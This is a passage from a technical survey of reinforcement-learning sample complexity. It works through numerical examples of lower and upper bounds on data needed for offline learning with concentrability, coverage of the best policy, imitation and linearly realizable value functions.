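Theorem 4 is consistent with the upper bound because C is at least Kᴴ for every dataset. The probabilities that μ assigns to the leaves sum to at most 1, so at least one of the Kᴴ leaves has probability 1/Kᴴ or less. Some policy reaches that leaf with probability 1, so the ratio for that leaf is at least Kᴴ, which is 1,048,576 in the example.

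Spreading the data evenly over all pairs in the tree, including those above the leaves, gives C = 2,097,150. For a shortfall of 0.038 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is then about 4 × 10¹⁵ records, ignoring constants. Both bounds are exponential in H, but the upper bound is far larger.

Part of the gap arises because C does not depend on what the learner already knows. On the tree, a sensible dataset would contain only records from the leaves. With 3.7 billion of these, the same as the number of episodes needed to try every model, the learner could compare all the coins reliably. Yet C is infinite for this dataset, because it contains nothing from the upper part of the tree. A finite C guarantees that learning is possible, but learning can also be possible without one when the models agree about the missing pairs.

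Chen and Jiang conclude from the theorem that concentrability is an assumption about the environment at least as much as about the data. If policies can lead to exponentially many different places, no dataset of moderate size can represent them all.

### Environments where a good dataset exists

C can be small even when there are many possible observations. Chen and Jiang show that in an environment with M hidden states in total and K actions, some dataset has C ≤ MK, even if the learner sees only images and never sees the same one twice. This assumes that the current image contains all the relevant information about the future. The robot in the five rooms has 100 hidden states, and for some dataset its C is at most 200.

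The proof constructs such a dataset from a few policies. Every distribution of images that a policy can produce is a mixture of M basic distributions, one for each hidden state, so all these mixtures lie in a space of at most M dimensions. Chen and Jiang choose up to M of these mixtures that span the largest possible volume. Any other mixture is then a combination of the chosen ones with coefficients between −1 and 1, because if a coefficient were outside this range, swapping the new mixture for the corresponding chosen one would increase the volume. The probability that a policy produces a given image is therefore at most the sum of that image's probabilities under the chosen mixtures, which is at most M times their average. Taking a random action at each image in the dataset contributes the factor K.

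The same counting of dimensions bounded the Bellman rank in the section on few hidden states, and Chen and Jiang describe Bellman rank as the counterpart of C for learners that explore. Xie and colleagues made the connection more direct. They proved that if an environment has low coverability and the list of value functions is complete, a learner can explore efficiently without knowing the good data distribution. After T episodes its regret is at most of order

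H √(C T ln(N/δ))

up to further logarithmic factors, where C is now the coverability. Like OLIVE, their algorithm always runs the policy of the most optimistic remaining function, and it never searches for a good distribution. As long as a policy keeps visiting pairs that earlier policies visited, its squared errors there must be small. Low coverability limits how often it can visit new ones.

### Corollary 6: a list of models needs no completeness

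A learner with a list of N models can satisfy the completeness assumption by construction. Chen and Jiang state this as Corollary 6. The learner builds F from the optimal value functions of all N models. It builds G by applying each model's Bellman update to each function in F, as in the proof of Theorem 4. It does not know which of the N updates is the true one, but realizability guarantees that the true model is on the list, so the true update of every function in F is in G. The minimax algorithm then finds a policy within ε of the best from

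order of C ln(N/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

records. There are at most N functions in F and N² in G, so the larger lists only multiply the logarithm of N by three. For N = 2²⁰ it rises from 13.9 to 41.6.

The result concerns data and not computation. A direct search would compare up to N³ pairs of functions, about 10¹⁸ in the example.

A learner that has only the N value functions cannot use such a construction, because it cannot compute the updates. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and good coverage are not enough for such a learner, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved a lower bound of this kind.

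*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) weakened the other assumption by requiring the data to cover only one good policy. Its theorem guarantees that the learner's policy will be nearly as good as that one. The learner keeps every model that fits the data and gives each policy a worst-case value, which is the lowest value any of these models predicts. It then outputs the policy with the highest worst-case value. The remaining models all fit the data, and the data cover wherever the good policy goes, so they all predict that policy's value almost correctly. Its worst-case value is therefore close to its true value. The chosen policy has a worst-case value at least as high, and its true value is no lower than its worst-case value because the true model is among those that remain.

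Covering one policy can be much easier. Suppose the data on the tree came from an experienced operator who took the correct action with probability 0.9 at each of the 20 steps. The operator would reach the better leaf in about 12 per cent of episodes, so the ratio for this leaf would be about 8 instead of at least a million. But the operator must already know most of the correct actions. If the data are spread uniformly over the leaves, the ratio for the best policy is still Kᴴ.

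This weaker form of coverage also does not help a learner that has to explore. In any environment, the distribution that the optimal policy produces covers that policy perfectly. Such a distribution therefore exists even when the policy is hard to find, as in the tree, where finding it takes exponentially many episodes.

### Why log N and C multiply

Theorem 4 and Corollary 6 both concern a learner with a finite list of models and a fixed dataset. The number of records it needs is exponential in H in Theorem 4 but proportional to log N in Corollary 6, and this difference is due entirely to C.

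The logarithm of N accounts for the samples needed to tell the models apart once the relevant records are available. A dataset, unlike an episode of exploration, does not depend on which model the learner currently believes, so the learner can check all N models' predictions against the same records, as in supervised learning. The coefficient C accounts for the samples needed to get enough records from the places where the models differ.

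In the two-model list from the first section, N is only 2, but the number of records needed still depends on C. The models differ only in what happens after going left from Start, and about a dozen records of that action are usually enough to identify the true model. If the action makes up 1 per cent of the dataset, C is at least 100, and the learner needs about 1,200 records in total. If the dataset does not contain the action, no number of records is enough.

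On the tree, each pair of models differs at only two leaves, but the dataset has to include all the leaves because any of them may be the best one. C is then about N, so C log N grows as N log N, like the number of samples needed to try every model. For the robot, C remains at most 200 even if the list contains a million models, because they all describe the movements of the same few hidden states.

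### Data from a policy fixed in advance

Chen and Jiang let the data distribution contain any states and actions in any proportions. In a hospital or a factory, data usually come from running some policy from the normal starting point, and the choice of policy may need approval before anyone has seen any results. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that this restriction makes learning exponentially expensive even in environments with few states. For S states, K actions and horizon H, the number of episodes must be at least of order

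K^min(S−1, H)/ε²

for every policy that one could choose in advance, provided it picks its actions from the current state alone.

The proof in RL Theory's lecture notes *Sample complexity in finite MDPs* uses a variant of the combination lock. It has K actions at each of the H positions in the chain and a final state where every attempt ends. An adversary who knows the data-collection policy chooses the correct action at each position to be the one the policy is least likely to take. The policy therefore completes the chain with probability at most 1/Kᴴ. Only the last transition in the chain earns a reward, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of either 2ε or −2ε. The learner must learn whether this mean is positive or negative to know whether entering the chain is worthwhile.

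For K = 2, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the environment has 21 states. The learner needs about 68 observations of the last reward to determine its sign with 95 per cent confidence. How long it takes to get them depends on who chooses the data:

| Source of the data | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Random play, fixed in advance | about 71 million episodes |
| Equal numbers of records for all 42 pairs of a state and an action | about 2,900 records |
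| A learner that adapts its actions | fewer than 100 episodes |

The adaptive learner finds the correct sequence within 21 episodes, as before, and then repeats it. The dataset in the second row contains the last transition in one record out of 42. So this environment, unlike the tree, has a dataset with good coverage, but no policy fixed in advance can reliably produce it.

Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best policy in the worst case. Any other policy gives some action a probability below 1/K in some state, and an adversary can make the correct path go through that action. Starting from a policy that is already good does not help either. In the chain, a policy that ends the attempt at once earns 0, which is only 2ε below the best possible value. Reducing this shortfall to ε still takes exponentially many episodes.

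In the discounted version of the theorem, the exponent is 32 when γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and there are at least 33 states. For K = 2, this means at least on the order of four billion episodes. If the goal is the average reward over an infinite future, no finite number of episodes is enough, because the policy's long-run value may depend on a transition that random play almost never reaches.

When transitions are deterministic, the number of states limits the exponent, because the shortest path to any state takes at most S − 1 actions and random play follows it with probability at least 1/K^(S−1). Xiao and colleagues state a nearly matching upper bound for random transitions too, but the limit does not hold in that case. Suppose the correct action in the chain moves the agent forward only one time in ten and otherwise leaves it where it is. With two actions, random play then gets past each position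 with probability 1/11 instead of 1/2. In a long episode, a policy that keeps repeating the correct actions still reaches the end of the chain almost every time. The number of episodes that random play needs therefore grows like 11 to the power of the chain's length, which is faster than the stated bound allows. This counterexample does not affect the exponential lower bound.

Xiao and colleagues also criticise the benchmarks for learning from datasets. The promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Like the experienced operator's data above, these data cover the best path well, and they show little about what a learner could achieve with data from an unfamiliar environment.

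### Many patients, one record each

Nair and Doshi-Velez extended these results to *contextual* environments, where the transitions depend on a label that the learner can see. Their motivation was personalised medicine, where each patient has known characteristics and the dataset contains one treatment history per patient. Each of the N models on the learner's list now describes how every type of patient responds to treatment.

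Chen and Jiang's lower bound shows that a variety of patients need not make the models easier to tell apart. In its simplest version there are N types of patient, N treatments and N models. Model i predicts that the best treatment for type θ is number θ + i, starting again from 1 after N. Any two models therefore disagree about the best treatment for every type, and a learner that settles on the wrong model treats everyone badly. But for any one patient, each treatment is the best one under exactly one model, so trying it mainly tests that model, as trying a leaf does in the tree. If the learner can try H treatments on each patient, it needs at least N/(162 H ε²) patients to succeed with probability above 2/3. With N = 2²⁰, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 patients and 647,000 trials. Replacing the N treatments with paths through a tree gives the same kind of bound with only K actions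 per step.

They also adapt Corollary 6 to this setting. If the records for each patient are independent draws from a distribution with coefficient C for every type, then a number of patients of order

C H⁶ ln(HN/δ)/ε²

is enough, with H records each and rewards of at most 1 per step. The number of types does not appear in the bound. It matters only through C, which has to cover the states that each type of patient can reach.

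By comparison, a learner that imitates the expert needs a number of patients that is polynomial in H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, with no factor of C. Nair and Doshi-Velez take this as a justification for imitation. But the guarantees differ, because the imitator can approach only the expert's performance, while the model-based learner approaches the best possible performance.

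Their example of two models that expert data cannot separate, which ended the previous section, also depends on how the learner uses its models. It assumes that the learner picks one model and follows that model's optimal policy. For ε = 0.1, the expert's path has an average reward of 0.55 in both models. Each model predicts 0.63 on a different path, which yields 0.5 if that model is wrong. A learner that follows Uehara and Sun's rule would compare the paths' worst cases and choose the expert's path, because 0.55 is higher than 0.5. This is within 0.1 of the best average reward, although the learner still does not know which model is true.

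## Good data and a tiny class of value functions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2021) proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture that good coverage and realizability are not enough for a learner that has only candidate value functions. The proof uses a list of two functions.

### Conjecture 8 and two dead ends

Conjecture 8 concerns a learner that is given the optimal value functions of a family of environments and sees states only through their value profiles. It states that for some family, no such learner can succeed with a number of records polynomial in C, the logarithm of the number of functions, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and 1/δ. Chen and Jiang could not prove it, but they showed why two standard approaches to proving it fail.

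Most lower bounds in learning theory start from a family of N models with a moderate log N, like the hidden-leaf tree. A bound for every algorithm must cover algorithms designed for that family. Such an algorithm can use the family as its list of models and, by Corollary 6, find a good policy from about C log N records. If C and log N are both moderate, the family therefore cannot give a large lower bound for learners that see the states.

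A learner restricted to value profiles cannot use the models. Sutton and Barto (2018) use a similar restriction to show that a learner cannot always estimate a function's Bellman error, because two environments can produce identical data even though the error differs between them. But their class of functions does not contain Q*, because every function in it gives the same value to two states whose optimal values differ.

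Chen and Jiang's Proposition 7 shows that using small environments cannot fix this flaw. Suppose Q* is on the list and the dataset has a similar number of records for every state-action pair. Then a learner that is given only value profiles can find a good policy from a number of records polynomial in S, K, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and 1/δ. It merges states with the same profile, estimates a model of the merged environment, and computes the best policy for that model.

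Merging is harmless because Q* is one of the functions in the profile, so states with the same profile have the same optimal values. For example, suppose an action earns 0.5 in state A and ends the episode, while in state B it earns nothing and leads to a state worth 0.5. With equal numbers of records from A and B, the action in the merged state earns 0.25 on average and leads to the state worth 0.5 half the time. The merged model gives the action a value of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct for both states.

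Proposition 7 requires records from every state, including those no policy can reach, while a small C requires them only from reachable states. The 2021 family relies on this difference.

### A hidden subset of states

The three-step version of the family, without discounting, is the easiest to follow. Only the learner's decision in the start state matters. Action 1 leads to a state, which this report calls Safe, that gives a reward of 3/8. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large set of middle states. The states in this subset are called *planted*, and the other middle states are decoys that no policy can reach.

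In a middle state, both actions have the same effect. A planted state leads to Win (reward 1) with probability α and otherwise to Lose (reward 0). A decoy leads to a state called Mystery (reward α/β) with probability β and otherwise to Lose. Planted states and decoys therefore both have value α.

The family has two halves with different parameters. Within each half, there is one model for every possible hidden subset of the given size.

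| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability α of Win from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability β of Mystery from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Mystery | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | 1 (worth 3/8, against 1/4) | 2 (worth 1/2, against 3/8) |

All models in the same half have the same Q*, because the value of a middle state does not depend on whether it is planted. The list of value functions therefore needs only two entries, one for each half. It also contains the value function of every policy, since actions after the first make no difference.

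One eighth of the dataset's records come from the start state, half from the middle states, and three eighths from Safe, Win and Lose. Both actions are equally common in each of these states. There are no records from Mystery, so the learner observes that some middle states lead to it but never observes the reward there.

This dataset has C = 16. Each of the two actions in the start state makes up 1/16 of the records, and a policy can take either with probability 1, so the ratio is 16. The same holds for the actions in Safe, Win and Lose. With M middle states, a policy reaches a given planted state and takes a given action there with probability at most 4/M. That pair makes up 1/(4M) of the records, so the ratio is at most 16. The decoys and Mystery do not affect C because no policy reaches them.

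### Why the records look the same

To choose the first action, the learner must find out whether α is 1/4 or 1/2. If it knew which middle states were planted, a few dozen records from them would be enough. But the dataset mixes planted states and decoys, and the overall frequencies are the same in both halves of the family:

- probability of Win: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in the first half, and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in the second
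- probability of Mystery: 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 in the first half, and 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 in the second
- probability of Lose: 1/2 in both

The rewards don't help either, since the only one that differs is in Mystery.

The learner can make progress only when the same middle state appears more than once. If one record shows action 2 leading to a middle state, that state must be planted, and another record that starts from it has outcome Win with probability α. With ten million middle states, though, a thousand random appearances contain a repeat only about 5 per cent of the time.

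For a learner that sees only value profiles, repeats don't help because all middle states have the same profile. Its records have exactly the same distribution in both halves, so no number of records is enough to tell the halves apart. This takes only four middle states, or nine states in total, and it proves Conjecture 8 as Chen and Jiang worded it. Proposition 7 does not apply because the dataset omits Mystery, and a single record from there would be enough to identify the true half.

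### The theorem and its cube root

The main theorem of *Offline Reinforcement Learning* covers learners that see the states themselves. For every S ≥ 9 and every γ between 1/2 and 1, there is a family of models with at most S states and two actions, a list of two value functions, and a data distribution with C at most 16. Any algorithm that uses fewer than c × S^(1/3) records has an expected shortfall of at least c′/(1 − γ) for some model in the family, where c and c′ are fixed constants. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, this shortfall is a constant fraction of the largest possible total reward.

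This goes further than the conjecture. S grows without limit while C, K and the number of functions stay fixed, so no formula in C, K, the number of functions, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and 1/δ, polynomial or not, can bound the number of records needed. This holds even if the learner knows the whole family and can use the states in any way.

The proof averages the distribution of the dataset over all hidden subsets in each half. If the two averages are within total variation distance 1/2, every learner has an expected shortfall of at least 1/32 on some model in the three-step version. Both averages are hard to compute directly, so the proof compares each with the dataset distribution from a reference environment that has no planted states. In this environment, action 2 leads to each middle state with equal probability, and every middle state leads to Win, Mystery and Lose with probabilities 1/8, 3/8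 and 1/2.

The distance from this reference depends on how much two independently drawn hidden subsets overlap. If half the middle states are planted, two such subsets typically share a quarter of all middle states. For n records, each pair of subsets contributes a factor of (1 + excess overlap)ⁿ, which stays close to 1 if the excess is small compared with 1/n. Larger overlaps can contribute a factor exponential in n, but their probability is about exp(−S/n²), ignoring constants. They become negligible once S exceeds about n³, which is where the cube root comes from.

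The proof covers n only up to (S − 5)^(1/3)/20, which is about five records for a million states. Showing that the learner needs a thousand records would take about 8 × 10¹² states. The argument about repeats suggests that the number of records actually needed for this family grows like √S, and it cannot grow faster. For example, with a million middle states, about 36,000 records contain about 40 matches between a result of action 2 and a later record from the same state, and 40 outcomes are enough to tell 1/4 from 1/2 with about 95 per cent confidence.

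### The family has to be enormous

The theorem is consistent with Corollary 6 because N is exponential in S. With a million middle states, there are about e^693,000 ways to choose half of them. Since log N is about 0.69 × S, Corollary 6 guarantees success only with a number of records proportional to S, which is well above the lower bound of S^(1/3).

The list of models has to be this large, because if log N were polynomial in the quantities that the conjecture allows, Corollary 6 would give a learner that contradicts the lower bound. Assuming a small class of value functions is therefore very different from assuming a small class of models. A learner that knows Q* is one of two functions may still have e^693,000 possible models to consider.

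Completeness fails in this family for the same reason. The value function of the first half assigns 1 to Win, 0 to Lose and 1/3 to Mystery. Applying the Bellman update of a model from the second half to this function gives a planted state 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and a decoy 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Each hidden subset therefore gives a different updated function. A complete class would have to contain all of them, so the logarithm of its size would also grow in proportion to S.

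The hardness result also requires random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, the squared-error test from the previous section works, and Chen and Jiang's analysis gives a polynomial guarantee from coverage and realizability alone.

### Too many states in the data

The dataset in this family covers every reachable state, but it is flawed because it also contains decoys. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls this flaw *over-coverage*. The coefficient C penalises a dataset for leaving out reachable states, but not for adding unreachable ones.

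A learner that can play episodes doesn't have this difficulty. However many states there are, it only needs to take action 2 about 40 times and count how often it reaches Win.

Xie and Jiang (2021) proved that realizability alone is enough under a stricter form of coverage, which requires that, after any state and action, each next state be at most C times as likely as it is in the data. The dataset here violates this condition because decoys lead to Mystery and the dataset has no records from Mystery.

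One might object that nobody could collect records from unreachable states by running policies. The second theorem of the 2021 paper answers this with a dataset that is a mixture of what several policies would produce. For any C ≥ 64, the number of records must be at least of order

min{S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))}

The construction stacks many layers of middle states. Decoys in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and only decoys in the last layer lead to Mystery. Action 2 can lead to a state in any layer, but deeper layers are exponentially less likely, so every policy reaches Mystery with exponentially small probability. The dataset can then contain Mystery just as rarely without raising C. All states are reachable, but the data still contain too many decoys in each layer for the learner to tell which states are planted. If C = 640 and γ = 0.95, the last two terms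 are each about a million.

### Four functions, completeness and data from the best policy

Chen and Jiang's guarantee for complete lists requires data that cover every policy, while Uehara and Sun's requires a list of models. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved that a complete list of value functions is not enough when the data cover only the best policy, even if the list has just four functions.

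In their environment, the learner first chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The learner does not know which action is which or how the middle states divide into the two equally large groups. Every state in group A leads to end state A, and every state in group B leads to end state B. There the learner chooses among three last actions:

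| | z | Good one of x and y | Bad one of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| End state B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The data come from a policy that chooses u and v equally often and always ends with z. The best policy earns an average total of 3/2 + Δ by going to group B and then taking z, so the data cover it with a coefficient of at most 2. The data contain no records of x or y, so the learner can't find out which of the two is bad.

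Both end states are worth 1 under optimal play, so every middle state is worth 1 too. Q* therefore depends only on whether u or v has the higher reward and whether x or y is the good last action, which gives four functions. The list is complete because updating any of the four step by step gives 1 for the middle states and the true values for the first step.

The learner should always finish with z, since guessing between x and y gives an average reward of −1/2 in end state A and −1 in end state B. With z, group A is worth 0 and group B is worth 1, so the first choice matters a great deal. To find the way to group B, the learner can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. It can also look for a middle state that follows u or v in one record and appears at the start of another, which reveals that state's group. This takes about √S records, as in the 2021 family.

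The resulting lower bound on the number of records is of order

(1/ε) × min{√S, 1/Δ²}

for any Δ between 0 and 1/4. More generally, Δ is the *value gap*, the smallest difference in any state between the optimal values of the best and second-best actions. The factor 1/ε comes from an extra start state that leads to the hard part with probability 4ε and otherwise to a part with no reward and no decisions.

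For two groups of 100 million states, a gap of 0.001 and 1,000 records from each of the three steps, the proof gives an expected shortfall of at least 0.40. Confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.001 leads to a loss of about 1 here, rather than 0.001 as in most problems, because the value of group A depends on a last action that the learner cannot safely choose. Even a learner that knew the optimal values of all states and actions covered by the data to within 0.001 would have this problem.

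This version would be easy if the data contained complete episodes, because the learner could see which end state followed u. Liu and colleagues therefore add more middle steps. At each one, the data-collecting policy takes a scrambling action half the time, which sends the agent to a random state from both groups. The learner can get the answer from an episode only if the policy never scrambles, which has a probability of about 1/2ᴴ. The bound becomes min{2ᴴ, √S, 1/Δ²}/ε, divided by a polynomial in H.

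As in the 2021 family, the number of models is exponential in S, so Uehara and Sun's guarantee still holds. The table shows the two lower bounds alongside the earlier results that Liu and colleagues list. "Yes" means that a polynomial number of records, independent of S, is enough.

| Value functions on the list | Policies the data cover | Complete list | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's | all | no | no (2021) |
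| Q* | all | yes | yes |
| Every policy's | the best one | yes | yes |
| Q* | the best one | yes | no (2026) |

### When covering the best policy is enough

Liu and colleagues split the learner's task into two parts. The learner first discards the functions that the data contradict, then must choose a policy without knowing which of the remaining functions is Q*. The lower bound shows that the second part can be hard even when the first goes well.

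A common rule for the second part is to pick the most pessimistic remaining function, the one that predicts the lowest optimal value, and follow its policy. Liu and colleagues give a simple example where this goes wrong. Suppose there is one state, and the two remaining functions predict the following values:

| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

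Function 2 has the lower optimum, 0.51 compared with 1, so the rule chooses y. If function 1 is correct, this choice loses the entire reward of 1, whereas action x would lose at most 0.02. The paper's algorithm instead looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture, with a small worst-case shortfall across all models whose Q* is still on the list. It gives less weight to a model if the remaining functions have large Bellman errors along that model's best policy, because the data should already have ruled out such disagreements for the true model.

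They give three conditions under which this choice is manageable:

- The value gap is large enough.
- The loss from a wrong action grows at least as fast as some power of its distance from the best action, which allows continuous actions with no gap.
- The objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The best policy is then unique and changes smoothly with the values.

Any of these can be combined with any of three conditions for discarding functions reliably, and seven of the nine combinations are new. The first condition is completeness. The second is a second list that contains the true ratio of how often the best policy visits each state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The third is low Bellman rank, together with a form of coverage suited to the rank and data in which each entry consists of two independent records from the same policy.

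With a value gap of Δ and completeness, their bounds combine to a number of records of order

C H⁵ log(N/δ)/(Δ²ε²)

if the learner knows the gap. Here C measures only the coverage of the best policy, N is the size of the product of the two function classes, and the reward at each step is at most 1. The factor 1/Δ² also appears in the lower bound, so a learner cannot avoid it when S is large. With the penalty, the dependence on ε is 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. Liu and colleagues also give the first guarantee of this kind for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used method that lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data, when it learns from a general class of functions.

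### Imitating an expert when the reward is known

In imitation learning, the learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards, and tries to do as well as the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied what the learner can gain from a small class of value functions or reward functions.

The first lower bound applies to learners that receive only recordings of the expert. Its construction uses deterministic transitions, random start states and only two steps. A class of two value functions contains the expert's value function for every model in the family, but the learner still needs on the order of S/ε recordings. The logarithm of the number of models again grows in proportion to S.

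The difficulty disappears if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the episode at a time. It collects states by running the policy it has learned so far and asks the expert for an action in each. Then it repeatedly finds the value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, and shifts its policy towards the actions with high values under that function. For total rewards of at most 1, OVI needs on the order of H⁵ log K log(N/δ)/ε⁴ questions, up to further logarithmic factors, where N is the number of value functions. On the family from the lower bound, one question in a state that the expert never visits is enough.

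A class of reward functions is much less useful, even if it has only one member. Viano and colleagues proved that when H = 2, a learner that knows the reward function exactly and can query the expert during its own episodes can still need on the order of S/ε episodes. The learner knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

In a simple example, each episode begins with probability 4ε in one of X hard start states, all equally likely, and otherwise in a state where the choice of action doesn't affect the reward. Each hard start state has two actions, one leading to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The learner knows both rewards, but either action could be the correct one in each start state, so there are 2^X possible models. Visiting a start state once lets the learner find the correct action there, by asking the expert or trying an action,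 but gives no information about the other start states. To bring its expected shortfall down to ε, the learner must have visited about half of the hard start states. For X = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 1.7 million episodes.

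## When the optimal values are linear in a few known features

In the last example every start state had its own correct action, so finding one of them gave no information about the others. Linear features are the standard remedy, because they tie the values of different states together. A *feature map* φ assigns d known numbers to each state and action, and the learner knows that

Q*(s, a) = φ₁(s, a)θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)θ_d

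for some unknown weights θ₁, …, θ_d. The right-hand side is the *inner product* of the vectors φ(s, a) and θ, written ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩. Anything the learner finds out about θ in one state applies in all of them.

If φ and θ have length at most 1, a list of at most (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ weight vectors is enough to come within ε of every possible θ, so log N is at most d ln(1 + 2/ε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 304, and the supervised formula from the first section gives about 62,000 labelled examples, however many states there are. Without noise, 100 labelled examples with linearly independent feature vectors determine θ exactly. It was therefore reasonable to hope that a learner would need only polynomially many episodes in d and H. The hidden-leaf tree doesn't rule this out, because its N value functions are linear only in about N features.

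### Features that are slightly wrong

The first negative result concerned features that describe Q* only approximately. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) used a binary tree in which one leaf has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. This is the hidden-leaf tree without noise, so the learner has to try the leaves one by one.

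The features are *nearly orthogonal vectors*. A space of d dimensions can hold only d vectors at right angles to each other. But if their inner products may lie between −γ and γ, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that about exp(γ²d/8) vectors of length 1 fit. (In this section γ is this tolerance, not a discount factor.) Random directions usually work, because the inner product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d in size. For γ = 0.1, a million vectors fit into 11,090 dimensions, and a trillion fit into about 22,200.

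Du and colleagues give each node at a level of the tree its own vector, and the feature of an action is the vector of the node it leads to. The weight vector θ for that level is the vector of the node on the path to the leaf with the reward. The linear function then predicts exactly 1 for that node and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the others, whose true value is 0, so its error is never more than 0.1. A learner given θ would act optimally everywhere.

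Finding θ is hard. Suppose the learner tries a leaf and receives 0. With exact features, this would give the equation ⟨φ, θ⟩ = 0, which removes one of the d dimensions. With an allowed error of 0.1, it implies only that the inner product lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Every candidate except the one for that leaf satisfies this, so the learner again has to eliminate leaves one at a time.

If η is the largest error of the linear function, the theorem requires a number of episodes of order

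min{S, 2ᴴ, exp(dη²/16)}

to find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9. This is exponential in H once η is of order √(H/d) and S is large enough. It holds even if the action values of every policy, and not just the optimal one, are linear up to η. Du and colleagues prove the same bound for models whose individual transition probabilities are linear up to η. There the allowance is more generous than it looks, since small errors in a million probabilities can add up to a completely wrong prediction. If the total variation distance between the linear model and the true one is small, polynomially many samples are enough.

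### A secret action in a process that soon ends

Du and colleagues left open whether a learner could avoid needing exponentially many samples if the optimal values were exactly linear. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that exact linearity is not enough. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) later gave a simpler family of examples that shows the mechanism more clearly.

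Each model has m actions, and action i has a unit vector v_i. Any two different vectors have an inner product between −1/6 and 1/6, which is possible in d dimensions with m as large as exp(d/288). Each model also has m states, one per action, and an end state that the process never leaves. An episode starts in one of the m states at random. One action, c, is the secret, and each choice of c gives a different model.

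What happens depends on the number p(i, j) = 1/3 + ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, which is always between 1/6 and 1/2. In a state i other than the secret's own, and before the last step, the actions work as follows:

| Action | Immediate reward | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, the secret | p(i, c) | end | p(i, c), at least 1/6 |
| i, the state's own action | 1/8 | end | 1/8 |
| any other action j | −p(i, j)/3 | state j with probability p(i, j), otherwise end | p(i, j) × ⟨v_j, v_c⟩, at most 1/12 |

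At the last step, every action's immediate reward equals its Q*. In the secret's own state, action c has a reward of 1/8 and is still the best. In the end state, one known action has a reward of 0 and the others have −1, so rewards in this family can be negative.

The secret is therefore the best action everywhere outside the end state, and its value exceeds the second-best action's by at least 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24. (In its own state the margin is 1/8 − 1/12, which is also 1/24.) This margin is the value gap Δ from the previous section. A constant gap should help, because a rough estimate of Q* is then enough to pick the best action.

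Q* is exactly linear. The feature of action j in state i is p(i, j) × v_j, the unknown weights are v_c, and one extra feature accounts for the 1/8 and the −1. The features do not depend on c.

An example shows how the linearity arises. Suppose action j has p(i, j) = 0.4 and ⟨v_j, v_c⟩ = 0.1. It gives an immediate reward of −0.133 and leads with probability 0.4 to state j, where the secret action would give a reward of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.433. Its total value is −0.133 + 0.4 × 0.433 = 0.04, which equals 0.4 × 0.1, or p(i, j)⟨v_j, v_c⟩. If the secret were another action with an inner product of −0.1, the immediate reward would still be −0.133, but the total would be −0.04.

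The value of an ordinary action contains information about the secret, but only through the optimal future reward. To observe that reward, the learner has to act optimally in state j, which means taking the action it is looking for. A supervised learner would receive the label 0.04 and have a linear equation for v_c, but the learner here isn't given labels.

### How rarely the secret shows

The learner gets information about c only if it takes the secret action or is still outside the end state at step H. Each ordinary action lets the episode continue with probability at most 1/2, so a learner using only ordinary actions is still outside the end state at step H with probability at most 1/2ᴴ⁻¹.

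Wang and colleagues compare each model with a reference environment that has no secret, as in the proof for the hidden path. Until one of the two events happens, the learner cannot distinguish its environment from the reference. In the reference it makes fewer than two decisions per episode, on average, before the process ends. In T episodes it therefore tries fewer than 2T different actions on average, and for a randomly chosen secret

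probability of any information ≤ 2T/m + T/2ᴴ⁻¹

With d = 4,000 features and H = 20 steps, there are about 1.08 million actions, and this probability is still below 0.19 after 50,000 episodes. These constants are poor, since ordinary regression would also need many examples with 4,000 features. But if both d and H double, the probability stays below 0.19 even after 50 billion episodes. By the theorem, any algorithm needs at least 2 to the power of c₁ × min{d, H} samples, for some constant c₁ > 0, to come within 0.05 of the best value with probability above 0.1.

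The family is a finite list of N = m models, and the proof covers every algorithm, including one that is given the list. For d = 4,000, the logarithm of N is only 13.9. Computing every model's Q* in advance would not help a learner, because its observations almost never depend on which model is true.

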